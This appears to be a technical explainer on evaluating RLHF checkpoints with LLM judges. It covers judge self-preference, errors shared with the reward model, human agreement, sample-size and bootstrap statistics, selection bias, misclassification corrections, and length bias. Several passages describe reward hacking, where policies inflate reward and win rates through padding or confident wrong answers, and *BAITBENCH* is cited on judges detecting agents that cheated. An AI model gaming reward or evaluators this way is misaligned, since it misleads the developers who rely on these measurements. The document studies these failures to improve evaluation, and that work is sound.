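Self-preference, in the broad sense, is a judge's tendency to favor answers from its own model family. It is hard to measure because those answers may actually be better. To address this, Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families evaluate the same answers to 194 prompts. They compared each family's support from its own judge with its support from the other three. Every family received more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.7. Using human labels to control for quality didn't reduce the effect. The judges also found text from their own family about twice as predictable, token by token. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

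Judges differ in whether they favor their own model or family. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was harder on its own. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge supported Qwen outputs 2.8 points less than the other judges did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) asked Claude and GPT judges whether AI agents had cheated on a task and found no clear leniency toward agents of the same family. That question is more factual than "which reply is better?", so the judges' style preferences may have less influence.

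A judge's constant preference for one model family mostly cancels out when the reference is the initial policy, because both answers come from the same family. But a Qwen judge that favors Qwen answers could raise the whole win-rate curve by several points when it compares a Qwen checkpoint with a Llama reference.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can also inflate a model's score when that model was trained on data generated by a model related to the judge. Preference labels could have the same effect. If a GPT model labeled the pairs used to train the reward model, reinforcement learning pushes the checkpoint toward the GPT model's preferences, while the initial policy stays fixed. A GPT judge may then increasingly favor the checkpoint as training continues.

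### Independence from the reward model

Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are the most serious problem for this check. If the judge overrates the same answers as the reward model, the win rate rises along with the training reward when both should fall.

Suppose a late checkpoint answers 100 of 500 prompts with confident but wrong claims, and the reference policy answers those prompts better. On the other 400, the checkpoint wins 220 comparisons. An independent judge that mistakenly prefers 20 of the 100 wrong answers gives a win rate of (220 + 20)/500 = 48%. A judge that favors confident answers, as the reward model does, prefers 80 of them and gives 60%. The developer would stop training based on the first judge's result but continue based on the second's.

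Models trained on the same labels can make the same errors, and so can models built on the same base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. On held-out pairs, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when one reward model selected the best of several answers, other reward models built on the same pretrained copy rated its choice more highly than those built on a different copy. The difference remained in the larger models.

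Eisenstein and colleagues first measured win rates with a larger reward model trained on the same labels as the smaller ones. Because its errors might match theirs, they added a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those labels. They collected eight verdicts from it for each order of the two responses and used the majority verdict.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs with known answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

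$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For these three judges, this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that its panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. A panel can average out one judge's quirks, but it can't expose an error that every member makes, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

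More encouragingly, Hossain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight judges. Many reward models are built on small open-weight models, so a frontier judge may share few of their mistakes. That is still a guess, because the small models in the experiment were prompted judges, not trained reward models.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family to grade the same answers every 20 training steps, and checks for a growing gap between their scores. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide such a gap, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount throughout training. This is true only while the bias has a constant effect. A judge that favors confident answers will be wrong more often as the policy becomes more confident.

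Reusing the training judge's instructions can also carry their errors into the evaluation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training judge's work, and gives them the same rubrics. This can reveal that the training judge misapplied a criterion, but not that the rubric left out something important.

The safest judge therefore has a different base model from the reward model, was not trained on the same preference labels, and uses a prompt written for the evaluation.

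### Agreement with people

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) traces the often-quoted figure of over 80% agreement between strong judges and people to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench test. The figure refers to general chat tasks. Agreement also depends on how ties are treated. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in that study agreed with one another about 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them.

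Newer models don't always reach 80% agreement with people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. A majority vote of three language-model judges did worse, at 69.2%. Agreement can be higher on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the question was whether a response broke a specific rule, the judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

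Raw agreement can look good when one side wins most of the comparisons. Suppose people prefer the checkpoint on 80% of pairs, and so does the judge. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 76% gives a kappa of only 0.25, compared with 0.52 if each side won half the time. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same raw agreement with the experts, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

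Combining several people's votes removes some of their individual errors, so a judge may match the majority vote more often than two people match each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that this doesn't show the judge is better than a person. A fair comparison tests the judge and one additional person against the same majority vote.

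A judge that agrees well with human annotators on ordinary answers may still miss over-optimization. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al.) reports that one GPT-4 prompt agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another, yet it failed to show over-optimization. The test set therefore needs answers from the stage of training where the reward model is likely to fail.

### How to test the judge

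About 200 hand-labeled pairs make a useful test. At least half should come from late checkpoints. Since these don't exist before the main run, the developer can train a small trial policy well past the point where its answers stop improving and use its late answers. The developer can then add pairs from the main run as it progresses. Two people should label each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and a third should settle disagreements.

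The developer then runs the judge on the same pairs in both orders and calculates its agreement separately for early and late checkpoints. A judge that agrees with people on 82% of early pairs and 60% of late ones is failing where the check needs it most. The developer should also separate the pairs in which the longer answer is better from those in which the shorter one is. An invented result, leaving out ties, might look like this:

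| Better answer, according to people | Pairs | Judge agrees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Shorter | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 156 | 78% |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines length bias as the judge's agreement when the longer answer is better minus its agreement when the shorter answer is better. Here that is 90% − 60% = 30 points, a gap that isn't visible in the overall agreement of 78%. If the policy later writes longer but worse answers, so that the shorter answer is better in 70% of pairs, the same judge's agreement falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

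Equal length doesn't guarantee a fair verdict. Zou and colleagues found that judges assessing answers about images often preferred the more detailed answer even when it contradicted the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when the more detailed answer was correct than when it was wrong. The difference was still 45 points after the researchers equalized the answers' lengths. A developer should therefore test a judge on some pairs in which the less detailed answer is better.

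The developer can use the same labels to test whether the judge's errors are independent of the reward model's. The developer runs the reward model on each pair and notes where it scores the wrong answer higher. If the reward model is wrong on 60 of the 200 pairs and the judge on 40, independent errors would overlap on about 60 × 40/200 = 12 pairs. Some extra overlap is normal because some pairs are hard for any model. But if the errors overlap on 30 pairs, the reward model shares three-quarters of the judge's mistakes, which is a good reason to try another judge.

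With only 80 pairs in a group, an agreement rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so small differences between candidate judges are weak evidence that one is better. If the developer rewrites the template after seeing the results, the new version needs a test on fresh pairs. After the developer chooses a judge, the labels can also help correct the win rate for that judge's errors.

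Once the run begins, the developer should keep the judge's exact model version, template, temperature, reasoning setting and rule for ties fixed, and save every reply. A provider can change the model behind a general name such as "latest", so the developer should use a dated version where one is available and rejudge the same 50 stored pairs at each checkpoint to detect changes. If the provider withdraws the model during the run, the developer has to test a replacement and use it to rejudge the stored answers from every earlier checkpoint.

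## How many comparisons are needed

Even with a reliable judge, a different set of prompts would give a different win rate, so the developer needs to know how much of a result could be due to chance.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose the prompts are a random sample of what users might ask, and the judge prefers the checkpoint's answer with probability p. Without ties, each verdict counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent verdicts divides the variance by N. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the random error:

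$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A win rate of 55% on 200 prompts has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 48% to 62%, so the checkpoint may be no better than the reference. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the same win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points and an interval from 52% to 58%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

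Ties reduce the variance of each verdict to p(1 − p) − t/4, where t is the share of verdicts that are ties, so with 20% ties the standard error on 200 prompts would be 3.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends estimating the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √N, which also works when the judge returns probabilities.

N is the number of independent prompts, which may be smaller than the number of verdicts. Judging 500 pairs in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a pair are closely related, so the developer should average them and use N = 500. Prompts can also be related, for example when several are about the same document. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times as large.

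Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the part of the error that comes from the policy's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third. Doubling the number of prompts would halve it, so extra answers are mainly useful when suitable prompts are scarce.

### Comparing two checkpoints

If the developer tests checkpoints A and B on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Some of that error arises because one set happens to be easier than the other, and using the same prompts for both checkpoints removes that part.

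With shared prompts and no ties, B's score minus A's is 1, 0 or −1 on each prompt. Prompts that both checkpoints win or both lose add nothing to the difference. If the outcomes differ on a share D of the prompts, and the win rates differ by δ, the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{D-\delta^2}{N}}$$

These standard errors determine how many prompts the developer needs. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the relevant normal values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The required numbers are

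$$N_{\text{separate}} = \frac{7.85\,[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)]}{\delta^2}, \qquad N_{\text{shared}} = \frac{7.85\,(D-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 3-point difference between two checkpoints with win rates near 50% takes 7.85 × 0.5/0.0009, or roughly 4,400 prompts per checkpoint, if each is tested on a separate set. If both use the same prompts, the number needed depends on D, the fraction of prompts on which their outcomes differ, which the developer can estimate from a trial run. The check needs about 860 prompts if D is 10%, 1,700 if it is 20%, and 3,500 if it is 40%. If the two checkpoints' outcomes were unrelated, D would be about 50%, and sharing prompts would save nothing.

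Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, because it uses graded scores and assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question. His stated assumptions, uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, imply a variance of 1/12, which would require about 727 questions. Yes-or-no verdicts usually vary more than graded scores, so neither figure is a safe target for a win-rate check.

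With 500 shared prompts and D at 20%, the smallest difference that the check can detect with 80% power is about 5.6 points. With 200 prompts, it is 8.7 points. Many of the rises and dips on a typical win-rate curve are therefore too small to interpret.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For two checkpoints, the developer draws N prompts at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and keeps both checkpoints' scores for each prompt together. The difference in win rates on this new sample is one bootstrap result. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In Python:

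```python
import numpy as np

# a and b hold each checkpoint's scores on the same prompts,
# in the same order: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
diff = np.array(b) - np.array(a)
results = [rng.choice(diff, size=len(diff)).mean()
           for _ in range(10_000)]
low, high = np.percentile(results, [2.5, 97.5])
```

Suppose that, of 500 prompts, the later checkpoint wins 60 that the earlier one loses and loses 40 that the earlier one wins. The later checkpoint is then 4 points ahead, with a paired interval of about 0.1 to 7.9 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about −2 to 10 points. If prompts come in related groups, the developer should resample whole groups.

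Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, since the standard error formula gives almost the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for corrected win rates, whose standard errors are harder to derive.

Testing every neighbouring pair of checkpoints produces false alarms. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

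### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate probably owes some of its score to chance. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 55%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest measured win rate averages 55 + 1.54 × 3.5, or about 60%, which a developer could mistake for a real peak.

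Testing all ten checkpoints on the same prompts reduces this bias. If the prompts favour the trained policy, every checkpoint gains, and that shared error doesn't affect which one comes first. If any two checkpoints have different outcomes on 20% of 200 prompts, the error specific to each checkpoint has a standard error of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. The highest measured win rate then averages about 58.4%. The shared error remains in the reported win rate, but it averages zero across prompt sets.

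The bias is also smaller when the checkpoints really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for it, assuming that both true quality and error follow normal distributions. If s is the standard deviation of true quality, e is the checkpoint-specific error and κ is the expected maximum of the standard normal draws (1.54 for ten), the average overstatement is

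$$\kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With s at 3 points and e at 2.2, choosing the checkpoint with the highest score gives a true improvement of about 3.7 points over the average checkpoint, but the measured improvement is about 5.8 points.

Repeated selection on the same prompts can make the exaggeration much larger. Hu and Tang studied programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. A developer who chooses once among ten checkpoints should see less exaggeration, but one who also uses the same prompts to tune the KL penalty and learning rate may see more.

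Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the bias in the top score on 14 public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They tested their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also show theoretically that the bias among equally good models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

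The simplest remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that were not used to choose it. The new score has no selection bias, however many checkpoints the developer considered. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses 64 prompts for selection and 64 others for testing. Sets this small leave a lot of random error. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

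Judging a fresh set of 500 prompts in both orders adds only 1,000 calls to the 10,000 needed for ten checkpoints. The set is no longer fresh if the developer dislikes the result, chooses another checkpoint and tests it on the same 500 prompts.

Testing on new prompts doesn't correct for errors the judge shares with the reward model. *PragReST* (2026) picks the checkpoint that scores highest on a fixed set of held-out questions, but it uses the same judge for this scoring as for the training reward.

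### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All the standard errors above describe uncertainty about the judge's preferences. If the goal is to estimate people's preferences, the judge's mistakes also count.

Let H be the share of prompts on which people prefer the checkpoint's answer, leaving out ties. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge agrees when people prefer the checkpoint, and q₀ the probability that it agrees when they prefer the reference. The judge's expected win rate is

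$$p = Hq_1 + (1-H)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge is right 80% of the time on both true wins and true losses, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Out of 100 prompts, the judge correctly identifies 48 of the 60 wins and mistakes 8 of the 40 losses for wins. Symmetric errors like these pull win rates toward 50% and shrink the differences between them. A true 3-point gap between checkpoints appears as 1.8 points, so if D stays at 20%, detecting it takes about 4,800 shared prompts instead of 1,700.

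If the judge's errors are asymmetric, a checkpoint can appear to beat the reference when the two are equally good. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, such a checkpoint gets a win rate of 60%.

Solving the equation for H gives a correction:

$$\hat H = \frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}$$

For the symmetric example, this is (0.56 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The developer estimates q₀ and q₁ from pairs that people have labeled, so the standard error must include the uncertainty in those estimates:

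$$SE(\hat H) = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{(1-H)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{H^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here m₁ is the number of labeled pairs in which people preferred the checkpoint, and m₀ is the number in which they preferred the reference. The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies errors in its inputs.

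Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs as the users, and its error rates were estimated from a random 10% of the human votes. The correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction can also make rankings worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates ranked the six models correctly in 86% of trials, and the corrected win rates did so in 46%. When the labeled share rose to 40%, the corrected win rates gave the right order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw win rates.

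### Combining human and judge labels

Once people have labeled some pairs, the developer could ignore the judge and calculate the win rate from those labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, if the judge's errors are symmetric, the correction beats this option only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of their seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

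Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same data. It starts from the human win rate on the labeled pairs and adjusts it using the judge:

$$\hat H_{\text{combined}} = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{other}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}})$$

The terms in brackets are the judge's win rates on the other pairs and on the labeled pairs. If the judge gives the checkpoint a higher win rate on the other pairs, the labeled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the estimate goes up. With λ = 1, this is the simple gap correction that Sood uses for a cheap judge. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, which brings λ close to zero when the judge is poor.

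In this example, a checkpoint has a true win rate of 60% and the judge is right 80% of the time. People label 200 randomly chosen pairs, and the judge labels those 200 pairs and 500 others.

| Method | Expected win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 500 pairs | 56% | 2.2 points |
| People only, 200 pairs | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Misclassification formula | 60% | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | 3.0 points |

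PPI++ is as precise here as about 267 human labels, so the judge saves the developer from collecting about 67 more. With unlimited judge verdicts, it would be as precise as about 308. A weaker judge saves much less. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. If its errors were symmetric and the two sides evenly matched, even unlimited verdicts at that accuracy would make 200 human labels only as precise as about 231.

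Several other methods use the same idea. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) derives a similar win-rate estimate from control variates, a standard technique for reducing noise in simulations. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where earlier results influenced which pairs people saw, so the labels are not a simple random sample. It gives more weight to labels from pairs that were unlikely to be selected.

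PPI++ needs new human labels for each checkpoint, while the misclassification formula can reuse old ones. The formula stays unbiased even if the true win rate has changed since people labeled the comparisons, but only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The misclassification formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead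 but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

These were marks for single answers, but Fiedler notes that win rates have the same bias. Anyone reporting a corrected win rate should give the judge's error rates and say which checkpoint produced the answers that people labeled.

### When the errors depend on length

The judge's error rates can change during RLHF because answers get longer and judges are sensitive to length. When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be concise, its AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9%. When they asked it to be detailed, the rate was 64.3% against the same reference answers.

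Suppose a judge has q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 60% when the checkpoint's answer is longer, and q₁ = 60% and q₀ = 90% when it is shorter. People prefer the checkpoint's answer half the time, whatever its length. Early in training, the checkpoint's answer is longer in half the pairs, so q₁ and q₀ both average 75%. Later, it is longer in 90% of pairs.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
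| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Raw win rate from the judge | 50% | 62% |
| Corrected with the earlier error rates | 50% | 74% |
| Corrected separately for longer and shorter answers | 50% | 50% |

The answers haven't improved, but the judged win rate rises by 12 points, and the standard correction doubles that gain. Lee and colleagues suggest the remedy in the last row, which estimates error rates separately for short and long answers, corrects each group, and then combines the results. This needs enough human labels in every group. It also corrects only for the features the developer thought to separate, so a judge that has begun to favor a confident tone would still distort the result.

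More prompts can't remove a bias like this. With 200 prompts, the later checkpoint's 95% interval runs from about 55% to 69%. With 20,000, it narrows to 61.3% to 62.7%, which looks far more convincing, but the estimate is still about 12 points too high. The typical total error, random and systematic together, falls only from 12.5 points to 12.0. After the first 200 prompts, the developer would learn more from 200 human labels on the later checkpoint's answers than from the other 19,800 prompts.

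## How longer and better-formatted answers raise reward and win rate together

RLHF usually makes answers longer and often adds lists and bold text. The reward model and the judge may both overrate length and formatting, so these are a likely source of shared errors.

### From preference labels to the win rate

The bias toward longer answers begins in the preference data. In the pairs that Kutalev and Markoff collected, the better answer was also the longer one in 56% of cases for extracting information from a text, 73% for open questions and 78% for summaries. Longer answers are often better because they cover more. But a label records only which answer won, and a reward model can learn length much more easily than accuracy or completeness.

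A reward model that has learned to favor length underrates good short answers. Kutalev and Markoff tried to prevent this by training theirs on equal numbers of pairs where the longer answer was better and pairs where the shorter one was. On summaries from their own SFT model, the reward model agreed with human judgments 72% of the time when people preferred the longer summary, but only 34% when people preferred the shorter one.

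Reinforcement learning lengthens the policy's answers because longer answers tend to score higher and adding a paragraph is easier than correcting a mistake. A judge with the same bias toward length then prefers these answers to the initial policy's shorter ones.

Suppose every extra 100 tokens adds 0.5 to the reward model's score and 0.4 to the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it prefers the answer. Suppose also that a real change in quality adds the same amount to both.

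| Change since the initial policy | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Win rate on quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, 130 tokens longer | +0.65 | 63% | 50% |
| Quality down 0.2, 130 tokens longer | +0.45 | 58% | 45% |
| Quality up 0.3, same length | +0.30 | 57% | 57% |

The checkpoint that got worse has a higher reward than the one that got better, and almost the same win rate. The same extra tokens raise both measures, so the two increases are not independent evidence of improvement.

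### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in real training runs. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, with human labels.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, ranked by users' upvotes.
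- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations, with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both replies, and its instructions for one of them asked for something unhelpful.

For each dataset, they compared the trained policy with its SFT starting point on 500 held-out prompts, using AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators as the judge.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
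| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain left at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |

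The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they can't come from some prompts needing longer answers than others. They are surprisingly strong given that the labels favor length only mildly. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. The model learned almost nothing from most pairs, and its confidence on them stayed close to zero. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer, so a slight preference in the labels had become the model's main rule.

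PPO does not always lengthen answers. When the researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness, where short refusals often score well, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make the answers longer. On the three original datasets, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers, raising the average on WebGPT from 100 to 164 tokens.

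To calculate the gain at similar length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from both models into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of answers in it:

$$G = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

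Here n_b counts the answers from both models in bucket b. In this invented example, three wide buckets take the place of many narrow ones:

| Answer length | SFT answers | Average reward | PPO answers | Average reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 | 0.00 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 150 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Long | 50 | 1.00 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 500 | 0.25 | 500 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

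The within-bucket gain is (350 × 0.20 + 350 × 0.10 + 300 × 0)/1,000 = 0.105, or 21% of the total gain of 0.51. The other 79% comes from the policy writing more answers at lengths that score well.

The calculation needs buckets that contain answers from both models. On WebGPT and Stack the two sets of lengths hardly overlapped, so the 2% for WebGPT comes from a small part of the data. Singhal and colleagues repeated the calculation for models trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT answers much closer to their original length. The share was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the 256-token limit before PPO began and had little room to grow.

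The share can be low even when the extra text is useful. If the policy learns to add a second reason that the user needed, the answer moves into a longer bucket and the calculation attributes the improvement to length. Every number in the formula also comes from the reward model, so G doesn't directly measure quality.

### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

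$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of exactly 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 100 tokens gets 0.64, regardless of content. The researchers also trained with this reward without a KL penalty. For a comparison without further training, they had the SFT model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The table gives each method's average length and its win rate against ordinary SFT answers.

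| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

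The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets, although random error could hide a difference of several points. A developer who saw only the 58% win rate on WebGPT could easily have concluded that the reward model had made the policy better at answering questions, even though rewarding length alone produced nearly the same win rate.

Length alone does not explain the win rates in this table. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote 18 more tokens than the SFT model and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers had 41 extra tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made answers 65 tokens longer but cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Training against the length-only reward must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the KL penalty discourages repetitive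 filler, which the SFT model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

On Stack, the improvement in win rate looks more like a pure length effect. Every method produced answers of about 250 tokens and won between 57% and 59% of comparisons, including the method that only picked the longest answer. More than half of PPO's reward gain on Stack was unrelated to length, but that part of the gain did not visibly raise the win rate.

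Other runs in the same paper produced shorter answers that the judge rated about as good as ordinary PPO's or better. On Stack, the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and still beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards gave 128-token answers that won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's 230-token answers.

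Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favor length, and their paper reports no human judgments of these policies. The experiment therefore can't show how much of a 58% win rate reflects a difference users would have noticed.

### When a longer answer is better

Length and quality often go together because, as Zou and colleagues point out, more informative answers are usually longer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that, in 50,000 human-labeled conversations from Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. Removing every effect of length would remove some real value. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized length during training, answers became about a sixth shorter, but accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

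A judge can correctly prefer complete answers and still overrate padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used controlled rewrites to test five judges on both. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. In another 25, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, but they disagreed about the padded ones. With ties counted as half, Llama 3.3 70B preferred the padded answer in 72% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred it in only 44%.

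Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the same idea to reward models and judges together. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because rewriting can itself leave traces, they also had the model rewrite each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39% of the time. The strength of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

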